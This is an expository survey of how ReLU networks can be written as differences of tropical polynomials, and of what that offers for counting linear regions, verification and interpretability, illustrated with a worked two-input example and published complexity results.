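# Tropical geometry of ReLU networks: what it offers verification and interpretability

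## How a ReLU network becomes a difference of two tropical polynomials

Tropical geometry studies functions built from only two operations, addition and taking a maximum. A ReLU network also uses only these operations if we treat multiplication by a fixed weight as repeated addition. Two groups independently made this connection exact at about the same time. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that such a network always equals f − g, where f and g are tropical polynomials, meaning maxima of finitely many affine functions. Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018) reached a similar correspondence one layer at a time in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*.

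A feedforward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each coordinate. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation is max(z, 0), so a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b computes max(w·x + b, 0). The neuron is on where w·x + b is positive and off elsewhere, and the border between the two regions is a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs.

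An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each neuron's maximum reduces to either its input or zero, so the network becomes a sequence of matrix products and additions, which is a single affine function. A network with finitely many neurons has finitely many patterns, so it is piecewise linear, meaning that the graph of its function consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet without gaps.

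The running example is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

v(x, y) = max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(x + y − 1, 0)

At the point (0.2, 0.3) only the neurons max(x, 0) and max(y, 0) are on, and v = 0.5. At (2, 3) all three are on, and v = 2 + 3 − 4 = 1.

### Tropical arithmetic and its polytopes

The tropical sum a ⊕ b is max(a, b), the tropical product a ⊙ b is a + b, and the tropical quotient a ⊘ b is a − b. So 2 ⊕ 3 = 3, 2 ⊙ 3 = 5 and 2 ⊘ 3 = −1. Powers are repeated products, so the tropical cube of 2 is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the a-th power of x is the ordinary product a·x. Most familiar laws of arithmetic still hold. For example, tropical multiplication distributes over tropical addition, as in 1 + max(2, 3) = max(1 + 2, 1 + 3). The additive identity is −∞, because max(a, −∞) = a, and the multiplicative identity is 0, because a + 0 = a. Tropical addition has no inverse,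 since no number z makes max(2, z) equal to −∞.

A tropical monomial is a coefficient times powers of the variables. In ordinary notation it is an affine function whose slopes are the exponents, so coefficient 5 with x² and y gives 5 + 2x + y. A tropical polynomial is a tropical sum of finitely many monomials, such as max(0, x + 1, 2x + 1), and it is always convex. The ReLU, max(z, 0), is a tropical polynomial with two monomials. A tropical rational function is the tropical quotient of two tropical polynomials f and g, which is the ordinary difference f − g. Unlike a tropical polynomial, it can bend downward as well as upward.

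A monomial is redundant if deleting it leaves the function unchanged. In max(0, x, 2x), for example, the monomial x is redundant because it reaches the maximum only at x = 0, where the other two reach it as well. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* that a monomial is redundant exactly when the set of inputs where it attains the maximum has lower dimension than the input space.

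The tropical hypersurface of a polynomial is the set of inputs where two or more monomials tie for the maximum, which is where the graph bends. For max(x, y, 0), it consists of three rays from the origin: one where x = y > 0, one where x = 0 > y, and one where y = 0 > x.

Most of what follows relies on the lifted Newton polytope. Each monomial gives one point, with its slopes as the first coordinates and its constant term as the height, and the polytope is the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For max(0, x + 1, 2x + 1) the points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), which form a triangle. The polynomial's value at x is the largest value of slope·x + height over this triangle, and a linear expression always reaches its largest value over a polytope at a vertex. Height enters with a plus sign, so only vertices on the upper side can matter. Here the middle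 point (1, 1) lies above the segment between the other two, and the function has three linear pieces. If the middle monomial were x − 5 instead, its point would be (1, −5), which is still a vertex but lies below the segment, and x − 5 would never attain the maximum. Charisopoulos and Maragos prove that the linear regions of a tropical polynomial correspond one to one with the vertices on the upper side of its polytope.

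Operations on polynomials correspond to operations on these shapes. The polytope of max(p, q) is the convex hull of the union of the polytopes of p and q. The polytope of p + q is their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each. A ReLU neuron max(w·x + b, 0) has two monomials, so its polytope is a line segment from the origin to the point (w, b). The polytope of a sum of neurons is therefore a sum of segments, which is called a zonotope. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) plus the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is the unit square.

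### The layer-by-layer translation

Negative weights are the only real obstacle to writing a ReLU network as a single tropical polynomial. Tropical polynomials are convex, but multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave, so a weighted sum of ReLU neurons is generally neither convex nor concave. Zhang and colleagues therefore carry two polynomials through the network and move every term with a negative weight to the other side of the subtraction.

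Suppose the outputs of one layer are F − G, where F and G are vectors of tropical polynomials. The next layer has weight matrix A, bias b and activation max(z, t), with t = 0 for a ReLU. Split A into A₊ − A₋, where A₊ holds the positive entries and A₋ holds the sizes of the negative ones. Before the activation the new layer computes

A(F − G) + b = (A₊F + A₋G + b) − (A₊G + A₋F).

Both brackets contain only nonnegative multiples of convex functions, so both are vectors of tropical polynomials. Call the left bracket H′ and the right one G′. The activation then gives max(H′ − G′, t) = max(H′, G′ + t) − G′. The whole update is three lines:

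- G′ = A₊G + A₋F
- H′ = A₊F + A₋G + b
- F′ = max(H′, G′ + t)

The layer's output, F′ − G′, is the input to the next layer. For example, the neuron max(x − 3y − 1, 0), from an example in the supplement to Zhang and colleagues' paper, has a negative weight on y, so it becomes max(x − 1, 3y) − 3y.

The polytope of F for each first-layer neuron is a segment. In the second layer, the polytopes of the weighted sums in H′ and G′ are zonotopes. The polytope of F′ is the convex hull of two zonotopes, which is usually not a zonotope, and the polytopes become harder to describe from there on.

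Applying the update through all the layers proves one direction of the equivalence theorem. The theorem assumes integer weights, real biases, and activations of the form max(z, t), where t = −∞ gives a linear output layer. Under these assumptions, networks compute exactly the tropical rational functions, which are also exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions with integer slopes. The scheme also covers activations such as the leaky ReLU and the absolute value, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

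For the other direction, one has to build a network from f and g. Three ReLU neurons can compute the maximum of two quantities, because max(p, q) = max(p − q, 0) + max(q, 0) − max(−q, 0). Taking the maximum of pairs of monomials, then of pairs of the results, and so on, computes a polynomial with r monomials in about log₂ r rounds. The resulting network for f − g needs at most max(⌈log₂ r_f⌉, ⌈log₂ r_g⌉) + 2 layers, where r_f and r_g are the numbers of monomials in f and g. For the running example, this bound is four layers, but two are enough.

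Trained networks do not have integer weights, but Zhang and colleagues assume them because the weights become exponents, and the exponents of an ordinary tropical polynomial are whole numbers. They argue that this loses little generality, because rational numbers can approximate real weights arbitrarily closely, and multiplying by a common denominator makes them integers while only rescaling the network. With real weights the same update still works, but it produces polynomials with real exponents, called tropical signomials, which they place "outside the realm of tropical algebraic geometry". Charisopoulos and Maragos allowed real exponents from the start, and their polytope rules hold without change. Lezeau and colleagues also allow them in TropicalNN.jl, a software library that converts networks into this form. The integer condition therefore matters little for verification and interpretability.

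As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee had already shown that ReLU networks with real weights compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions, with a bound on depth that depends only on the number of inputs. The splitting into convex parts is older still. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich call it folklore in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024) and trace it to work from 1986 and 1987. The tropical view adds the polytopes, which turn questions about linear regions into questions about vertices. This helps only where the polytopes are easier to handle than the weights that produced them.

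### The running example in tropical form

The first-layer weights of the example are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). None is negative, so G begins as zero and F is just the list of the three neurons. The output weights are 1, 1 and −1. The positive ones send max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) into H′, and the −1 sends max(x + y − 1, 0) into G′. The output layer has no ReLU, so F′ = H′. Multiplying out the sum gives

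f = max(0, x, y, x + y) and g = max(0, x + y − 1).

The lifted points of f are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). They are the corners of a flat unit square at height 0, which is the Minkowski sum of the segments of two neurons. Because the square is flat, all four corners lie on its upper side, so f has four linear regions, the quadrants of the plane. The polytope of g is the segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −1), and g has two linear regions, one on each side of the line x + y = 1.

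Overlaying the quadrants on the two half-planes gives the regions of v:

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | f | g | v = f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0, y < 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | x | x | 0 | x |
| x > 0, y < 0, x + y > 1 | x and x + y − 1 | x | x + y − 1 | 1 − y |
| x < 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | y | y | 0 | y |
| x < 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | y and x + y − 1 | y | x + y − 1 | 1 − x |
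| x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | x and y | x + y | 0 | x + y |
| x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | all three | x + y | x + y − 1 | 1 |

The four regions of f and the two regions of g could overlap in eight ways, but one overlap is empty because x and y cannot both be below zero while their sum is above one. Of the seven that exist, only the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is bounded.

When f and g bend by equal amounts along the border between two neighbouring overlaps, f − g is the same affine function on both, and the overlaps merge into one region. The merged region need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pyramid standing on a square in an otherwise flat plane, where the flat part is one region with a hole in it. Definitions of a linear region also differ. Under the one that Lezeau and colleagues use, two wedges that have the same function but touch only at a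 corner are two regions, and under others they are one. The seven functions in the table are all different, so the count here is seven under any of these definitions.

### One function, many pairs

Adding the same convex function to f and g leaves f − g unchanged, so every piecewise-linear function can be written as such a difference in infinitely many ways. In the running example, adding max(0, x − y) to both f and g increases the number of non-redundant monomials from four to six in f and from two to four in g, without changing v.

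Sometimes the smaller pair is far from obvious. Tran and Wang (2022), in *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions*, consider the function that equals the smaller of x and y when both are positive and 0 otherwise. It can be written as max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(x, y, 0), with four monomials in f and three in g, or as max(x + y, x, y) − max(x, y), with three in f and two in g. Deleting redundant monomials does not find these smaller pairs. Lezeau and colleagues give the example max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x), which has the same f as the running example. Neither polynomial has a redundant monomial, but their difference is just max(0, y).

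Tran and Wang proved that the smallest pair is unique for functions of one variable, and constructed a smallest pair for functions of two variables whose pieces are all cones with a common tip. They suggested that the construction might extend to more dimensions. Brandenburg and colleagues showed that it does not extend in the suggested way, and they report that no finite procedure is known that guarantees a smallest pair in general. They instead fix in advance where f and g may bend. The possible pairs then form a polyhedron, and every smallest pair is one of its vertices. Checking all the vertices therefore finds a smallest pair, though there may be many vertices to check.

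For networks with one hidden layer, Brandenburg and colleagues prove that putting the neurons with positive output weight into f and those with negative output weight into g gives the unique smallest pair, provided that no two neurons switch along the same hyperplane. Pairs that differ only by adding the same affine function to both halves count as the same. The running example shows why. For any convex g, f = v + g must bend upward wherever v does, and v bends upward along all of the lines x = 0 and y = 0, so f has at least four regions. Likewise, g = f − v must bend along x + y = 1, so it has at least two. The pair from the recurrence meets both minimums.

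Deeper networks have no such guarantee, so a number computed from f and g, such as a count of monomials, describes the chosen pair and not the network's function. Lezeau and colleagues state this caveat about their own measures.

### The growth of the monomial list

The recurrence leaves sums of maxima unexpanded, but listing a polytope's vertices or a formula's monomials requires expanding them. A maximum of k terms plus a maximum of m terms is a maximum of k·m terms, one for each pair. A ReLU neuron is a maximum of two terms, so each neuron that enters f can double the number of terms in f.

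Most of the monomials in the formal list are redundant. For example, a layer of twenty ReLU neurons on two inputs, all with positive output weights, has a formal list of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 monomials. But the twenty lines along which the neurons switch cut the plane into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of the monomials are needed. When the output weights have mixed signs, the growth is divided between f and g. The supplement to Zhang and colleagues' paper has a network with five hidden neurons, output weights 1, 2, 1, −1 and −3, and a ReLU on the output. The recurrence gives 8 monomials in H′ from the three positive weights and 4 in G′ from the two negative ones. F′ collects both lists, so it has 12 entries, one of which is a duplicate.

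Depth makes the growth much worse. In a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and only positive weights, each second-layer neuron can have 1,024 monomials, and a sum of ten such neurons expands to 1,024¹⁰ monomials, roughly 10³⁰. The expansion treats each appearance of a first-layer neuron as a separate choice, so nearly all of these monomials have the same neuron on in one place and off in another, which no input can produce.

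One can avoid the expansion by leaving the sums as they are. Tran and Wang compare the number of monomials after expansion with what they call factorization complexity, which is the total number of monomials in the separate terms, minus the number of terms, plus one. For the twenty neurons it is 40 − 20 + 1 = 21, against 211 after expansion and pruning. They prove that for terms with generic parameters and at least two inputs, the expanded form is always larger, and they give a lower bound on the difference. Here the bound is 190, the number of pairs of neurons. But the compact form is a sum of twenty ReLUs, which is the original layer.

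Lezeau and colleagues measured how many monomials were redundant in small networks. They trained a classifier with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons for 200 epochs, and throughout training the list of monomials was considerably longer before pruning than after. Among randomly initialized networks with equal numbers of neurons, those with two hidden layers kept substantially more non-redundant monomials than those with one. Pruning requires solving a linear program for each monomial, so the full list has to be written out first. Their direct method for finding the regions of f − g then needs up to (st)² checks on polyhedra, where s and t are the numbers of monomials in f and g. Part of this computation is unavoidable, since counting the regions of a deep network is NP-hard.

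### What verification and interpretability need from it

Verification means proving that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, for instance that v never exceeds 1 on the unit square. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, which runs every tool on networks and specifications in standard formats to compare scalability and speed. A tropical form helps verification if it makes proofs faster or bounds tighter, and nobody has to read f or g. Mechanistic interpretability instead aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to break a network into more interpretable parts as an open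 problem, and asks whether there is a single correct way to do it. A list of a million monomials does not explain a network's mechanisms. Many pairs (f, g) also give the same function, so a pair needs some further tie to the network's own neurons before anyone can call it a mechanism.

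## Counting and computing the linear regions of a network

The number of linear regions became a standard measure of a ReLU network's expressive power after Pascanu, Montúfar and colleagues studied it in 2013 and 2014. The reasoning was that a function with more linear pieces can follow a more complicated pattern. The count also matters for verification because the network is a single affine function on each region, so a linear program can check a linear property there. With a complete list of regions, verification would take a finite number of these checks, and the architecture limits how many.

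### The most regions one layer can have

In a layer of n ReLU neurons with d inputs, each neuron switches along a hyperplane that does not depend on the output weights. To bound the number of linear regions from above, we may therefore assume that all the output weights are positive. The weighted sum of the neurons is then a single tropical polynomial. Its lifted polytope is a zonotope, the Minkowski sum of n segments in d + 1 dimensions, and the linear regions correspond to the vertices on the zonotope's upper side.

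Zhang and colleagues count those vertices with a theorem that Gritzmann and Sturmfels published in 1993. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. A zonotope of n segments in D dimensions has at most 2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, D−1)] vertices, and it has exactly that many when the segments are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. The count then takes three steps:

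- With D = d + 1, the whole zonotope has T = 2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d)] vertices. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so its upper and lower sides have equally many.
- Vertices on the rim belong to both sides. They are the ones that remain vertices when we drop the height coordinate, which leaves a zonotope in d dimensions. There are S = 2·[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] of them.
- The upper side therefore has (T + S)/2 vertices. Since C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), this equals C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

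For the running example, n = 3 and d = 2, so T = 8, S = 6 and the bound is 7. The zonotope is a slanted box with eight corners, and dropping the height coordinate turns it into a hexagon. Only the corner (1, 1, −1) is not on the upper side, because it lies directly below (1, 1, 0). It represents the pattern in which only the neuron max(x + y − 1, 0) is on, which no input produces. The running example has seven regions, the maximum for its size.

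For ReLU layers, the zonotope argument is a second proof of a known result, and the same number follows without polytopes. In the plane, the k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones and adds k regions, so n lines give 1 + n + n(n−1)/2. The corresponding formula for hyperplanes in any dimension is classical. Charisopoulos and Maragos also derived the one-layer bound from polytopes, as a refinement of earlier upper bounds, and they note that other researchers had independently improved those bounds.

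### Several layers

Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to deep networks one layer at a time. The layers so far divide the input space into convex pieces and are affine on each. Within one piece, the values that reach the next layer lie in a flat set of at most d dimensions, however wide the layers are. The next layer's n neurons cut this set into at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) pieces. Each hidden layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most that sum, so the bound for the whole network is the product of the sums over its hidden layers. The theorem assumes that every hidden layer has at least d neurons.

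A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons can have at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions, while one with a single layer of twenty neurons can have at most 211. With d inputs and h hidden layers of width n, the bound grows like n to the power dh, which is polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth. In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues constructed networks whose region counts come close to this bound.

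Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not improve on the one Raghu and colleagues proved in 2017. Their bound is also narrower, because it assumes integer weights. They aimed to show that tropical geometry could produce the result. The polytopes give only the factor for a single layer, and the argument for multiplying these factors across layers is about affine maps and needs no tropical algebra.

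### What the polytopes proved that was new

A maxout unit of rank k outputs the largest of k affine functions, so a ReLU neuron is a maxout unit of rank 2 with one function fixed at zero. At rank 3 or more, a unit bends along pieces of hyperplanes that end where they meet, so region-counting formulas for complete hyperplanes no longer apply. The polytope description still works, with each unit contributing the convex hull of k points instead of a segment. The layer's polytope is the Minkowski sum of these hulls, and the regions correspond to the vertices on its upper side.

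Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, used this correspondence to find the exact maximum number of regions for one layer of maxout units. They combined Weibel's formula, which gives the face count of a large Minkowski sum in terms of the counts of small partial sums, with Adiprasito and Sanyal's solution to the upper bound problem for such sums. For n units of rank k on d inputs with biases, the maximum is the sum of C(n, i)·(k−1)^i for i from 0 to d. With k = 2 this is the ReLU bound. Ten units of rank 3 on two inputs can produce 1 + 20 + 180 = 201 regions, compared with 56 for ten ReLU neurons. The results also answer a question about polytopes that is unrelated to networks.

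The other new results concern depth. The layer-by-layer construction in the previous section computes the maximum of n numbers by comparing them in pairs, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Researchers conjectured that no network of any width could do it with fewer. Haase and colleagues proved this in 2023 for networks with integer weights, using a parity argument about lattice polytopes (those whose corners have whole-number coordinates).

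The smallest case, max(0, x, y), shows how the argument works. The slopes of its monomials are the corners of a triangle with area ½, which we take as the unit of area. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer and integer weights computes this function as f − g. We can set the biases to zero because the function scales with its input. The polygons of f and g are then sums of segments with whole-number coordinates. Such a polygon splits into parallelograms of whole-number ordinary area, so its area in triangle units is even. But f = g + max(0, x, y), so the polygon of f is the Minkowski sum of the polygon of g and the triangle. Its area is the area of g's polygon, plus 1, plus a cross term that is always even for lattice polygons. The area of f's polygon would therefore have to be odd, which contradicts its being even. So a network with integer weights needs two hidden layers to compute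 the maximum of three numbers. In higher dimensions, the cross terms have coefficients C(D, i), which are all even for 0 < i < D when D is a power of two, and this allows the argument to extend to more layers.

Integer weights matter here, although they hardly matter for the translation into tropical form. Multiplying out denominators turns a rational network for the maximum into an integer network for a multiple of the maximum. This also enlarges the triangle, and doubling its side gives it area 4, so the parity obstacle can disappear. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) surveys the later results. Averkov and colleagues (2025) extended the lower bounds to rational weights, and Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved bounds for networks that may bend only in ways compatible with the hyperplanes where two inputs are equal. Bakaev and colleagues then refuted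 the general conjecture by constructing shallower networks for the maximum. Their networks compute the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, whereas comparing in pairs takes three.

The best known constructions for the maximum of n numbers still have depth that grows logarithmically with n, so the refutation changed only the constant. Grillo and Montúfar study typical networks instead of the maximum function. They prove that most architectures have an open set of weights that give functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, whatever its width.

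### Typical counts are far below the maximum

The product bound applies to the best case over all possible weights, but Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that randomly initialized ReLU networks have far fewer regions on average. Whatever the depth, the average number of regions grows at most roughly like the total number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, and in their experiments it stayed near that level during training. For six hidden layers of ten neurons on two inputs, the product bound is 56⁶, about 31 billion, while the square of the number of neurons is 3,600. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) also cites an observation that the number of regions grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

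This gap comes from depth. In one hidden layer, randomly chosen lines are almost always in general position, so a random layer reaches its bound. In a deep network, the count multiplies only if the first-layer regions are large enough and later neurons switch inside them. Random weights seldom meet these conditions in every region.

### Six definitions of a region

Counting linear regions exactly requires a precise definition of a region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, find six definitions in common use and sort earlier papers by which ones they adopt. They illustrate the differences with a network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) and has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

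| Definition | What counts as one region | Count for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | A piece in the smallest possible division into convex polyhedra on which the function is affine | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
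| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs on which the function equals one given affine function, connected or not, if this set has full dimension | 3 |

The function has three formulas: it is 0 where x < 0 and y > 0, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else. The area with formula −y consists of the lower half-plane and the wedge 0 < y < x. It is connected but not convex, and covering it takes two convex pieces, which brings the count to four. The network's neurons also switch along x = 0 in the lower half-plane, although the output does not bend there, so there are five proper activation regions. The last two activation patterns occur only on the line y = 0, one for x ≤ 0 and one for x > 0. They have no area, so they count only under the first definition.

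The counts never increase from one row of the table to the next, and Stargalla and colleagues give examples where they decrease at every step. Open and closed connected regions differ because a closed region can extend along a thin slice of another one. For example, the function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin, so they form two open connected regions but one closed connected region. An algorithm that merges pieces must therefore specify what counts as touching. Wang's 2022 algorithm merges any two pieces that share a point and have the same function, but Stargalla and colleagues show that this does not produce the closed connected regions it was meant to find. The algorithm can instead count open connected regions if it merges only full-dimensional pieces that share a boundary of dimension d − 1.

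### How hard counting is

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy under all six definitions. For the four that depend only on the function the network computes, the test groups the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane and checks whether their bends cancel. If they cancel in every group, the function is affine and has only one region.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof starts from a set of hyperplanes through the origin, whose cells are already #P-hard to count. They assign each hyperplane one ReLU neuron, oriented so that all the neurons are on at some common point, and add up the outputs. Each cell then has a different affine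 function, so under every definition the network has exactly as many regions as the hyperplanes have cells. Whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count for one hidden layer remains open.

With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-complete under the four function-based definitions. Wang had proved hardness only for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. The new proof encodes a logical formula in n true-or-false variables as a network with n inputs. One part of the network subtracts a penalty for each clause that an assignment of zeros and ones fails to satisfy. Another part is zero at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 and negative elsewhere. The network then adds a small constant and applies a final ReLU, so its output is positive only in small boxes around satisfying assignments. If the formula has no satisfying assignment,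 the network is zero everywhere and has one region; otherwise it has more.

Approximating the number of regions is also hard. For three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2ⁿ + 1, where n is the number of inputs. For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker hardness result, with a factor that is still nearly exponential in n. Unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability fails, no algorithm for two or more hidden layers can run in less than exponential time in n.

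The same construction shows that deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete, whereas for one hidden layer it takes polynomial time. A tropical normal form would give each function a single standard pair (f, g), so comparing pairs would decide whether two networks are equivalent. For networks with two or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute such a form unless P = NP.

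Polynomial memory is enough to count activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions. For the two activation-based counts, the algorithm goes through every on-off pattern, uses linear programs to test the dimension of its set of inputs, and stores only a counter. For affine regions, storing every function already found could take too much memory, so the algorithm loops over all affine functions whose coefficients have few enough bits to occur, and checks for each one whether some pattern produces it. Both methods take exponential time in general. For convex regions, Stargalla and colleagues know of no finite algorithm, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the input space.

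### An exact algorithm in tropical form

Lezeau and colleagues compute the closures of the open connected regions directly from f and g. Applied to the running example, their algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the regions of f and of g. Each is the set where one monomial is at least as large as all the others, which is a polyhedron given by linear inequalities. Here f has four quadrants and g has two half-planes.
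2. It intersects every region of f with every region of g, which gives eight overlaps.
3. It keeps the overlaps that have full dimension. For an overlap with inequalities Ax ≤ b, a linear program finds the largest ε for which Ax + ε ≤ b has a solution. If ε is positive, a small ball fits inside. The triangle with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1 gives ε = 1/3. The overlap with x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≥ 1 gives ε = −1/3, so it is empty and the algorithm drops it.
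4. It computes the affine function f − g on each remaining overlap and groups the overlaps that have the same function. Within a group, it joins two overlaps if they share a boundary of dimension d − 1 or more. Each connected cluster is one linear region.

All seven functions in the running example are different, so step 4 merges nothing. That step does matter for the earlier example, max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x) = max(0, y), where four overlaps have full dimension. The function is 0 on two of them and y on the other two, so they merge into the correct two regions.

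Pruning f and g beforehand reduces the number of overlaps, but it needs the expanded lists. Lezeau and colleagues therefore offer a second version that works through the layers. It starts with the whole input space as one piece and the identity as its affine map. At each layer, it substitutes each piece's affine map into the layer, cuts the piece wherever the layer bends, and records the new maps. It merges pieces only at the end.

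In the layerwise version, the cuts for a ReLU layer are the hyperplanes where neurons switch on or off, so the method needs no global pair (f, g) and no polytopes. Lezeau and colleagues describe it as a generalization of Wang's algorithm. The tropical formulation adds a single procedure for every activation that is a difference of maxima, including maxout, and a proof that the merged pieces are the regions of the stated definition.

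### The size of network it can handle

TropicalNN.jl, which implements both versions, can use exact fractions or floating-point numbers. For networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, Lezeau and colleagues tested widths from 10 to 60 with 30 random initializations each. At width 60 the library found about 1,800 regions on average and took tens of seconds. The one-layer bound for this size is 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831, so these random layers reach or nearly reach the maximum. Expanding such a layer could take up to 2⁶⁰ monomials, so only the layerwise version is practical at this width.

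The experiments also covered networks of one to six hidden layers with ten units each, using ReLU units or maxout units that take the largest of three values. Region counts and running times rose steeply with depth. The two activations gave similar counts up to five layers, but the maxout networks had more regions at six. Networks of the same shape differed more as they became deeper, so a single random network is a poor guide to the complexity of a deep architecture.

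Their largest input space was MNIST's, which consists of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained classifiers with one or two hidden layers of 4 to 8 neurons. At width 8, the networks with two hidden layers had more than 10,000 regions on average, and enumerating them took on the order of 1,000 seconds. One hidden layer of 8 neurons has at most 2⁸ = 256 activation patterns, and two such layers have at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The small number of neurons kept the computation possible despite the 784 inputs. At the larger widths, the networks with two hidden layers had many more regions than those with one, but their test accuracies were close.

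A complete list of regions also makes it possible to measure more than their number. Lezeau and colleagues recorded the area of each bounded region for the ten-neuron classifier whose monomials they counted during training. A few very large regions dominated the mean area, which changed by several orders of magnitude and sometimes spiked, while the median stayed small and much steadier. The maximum number of corners per region changed only slightly. They present this as a demonstration on one small network and draw no general conclusion about training.

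### The Hoffman constant as a search radius

Several enumeration methods search only a bounded box of inputs, so they miss any region entirely outside it. Lezeau and colleagues calculate how large the box must be to reach every region, using a constant that Hoffman introduced in 1952 for systems of linear inequalities.

Suppose the system Ax ≤ b has a solution, and let u be any point. The violation at u is the largest positive entry of Au − b, or zero if there is none. The Hoffman constant H(A) is the smallest number such that the distance from u to the nearest solution is at most H(A) times the violation, for every u and every b for which the system has a solution. Distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. For the single inequality 0.1x ≤ b, a violation of 1 means the nearest solution is 10 away, so the constant is 10. The constant is large when a row of A has only small entries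 or when two rows point in nearly opposite directions.

Each overlap between a region of f and a region of g is defined by linear inequalities that make one chosen monomial of f and one of g the largest. A point x violates these inequalities by at most the gap between the largest and smallest monomials of f at x, or the corresponding gap for g if that is larger. If H(f, g) is the largest Hoffman constant over all the full-dimensional overlaps, the distance from x to any region is at most H(f, g) times the larger gap.

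In the running example, all four monomials of f equal 0 at the origin, and the two monomials of g equal 0 and −1, so the gap is 1. The largest Hoffman constant over the seven overlaps is 2. A box from −2 to 2 in both coordinates therefore must meet all seven regions. A box from −1 to 1 is also enough, because the two farthest regions touch the points (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The bound is safe, but it can be slow to compute or loose. Computing the constant exactly means searching through subsets of inequalities, and the general problem is NP-hard. On random pairs with seven and three monomials in twelve variables, a brute-force search took about 30 seconds, and a method by Peña, Vera and Zuluaga gave the same answer in about half a second. An upper bound based on singular values is faster to compute, but for seven and eight monomials in two variables it exceeded the true constant by about 20,000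 on average. A box of that size would be of little practical use. The radius also depends on the chosen pair (f, g). Lezeau and colleagues demonstrated the full procedure on a network with four hidden neurons.

### Enumeration without tropical algebra

Most published methods for enumerating regions do not use tropical algebra. Stargalla and colleagues list several that move from region to neighbouring region, including one by Gaines and Bi from 2026. Such a method starts with the activation pattern of one input, for which every neuron gives one linear inequality. Linear programs then identify which inequalities form the region's walls. Crossing a wall switches that wall's neuron on or off and leads to the next region.

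In the running example, the triangle with x and y on has three walls. Crossing one turns off x, turns off y, or turns on x + y − 1. Repeating the step from the new regions finds the remaining three. The walk never has to check the impossible eighth pattern, so its running time depends mainly on the number of regions that exist, not the number of conceivable patterns. This advantage grows in deep networks, where most patterns never occur.

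Balestriero and LeCun compute the cells of hyperplane arrangements recursively through the layers. Serra and colleagues count the activation regions in a bounded box using mixed-integer programming, with on-off variables representing the neurons. SplineCam, a tool by Humayun and colleagues, also restricts the search to a bounded set of inputs. A box from the Hoffman constant could make these bounded searches complete, provided the constant is small enough to be useful.

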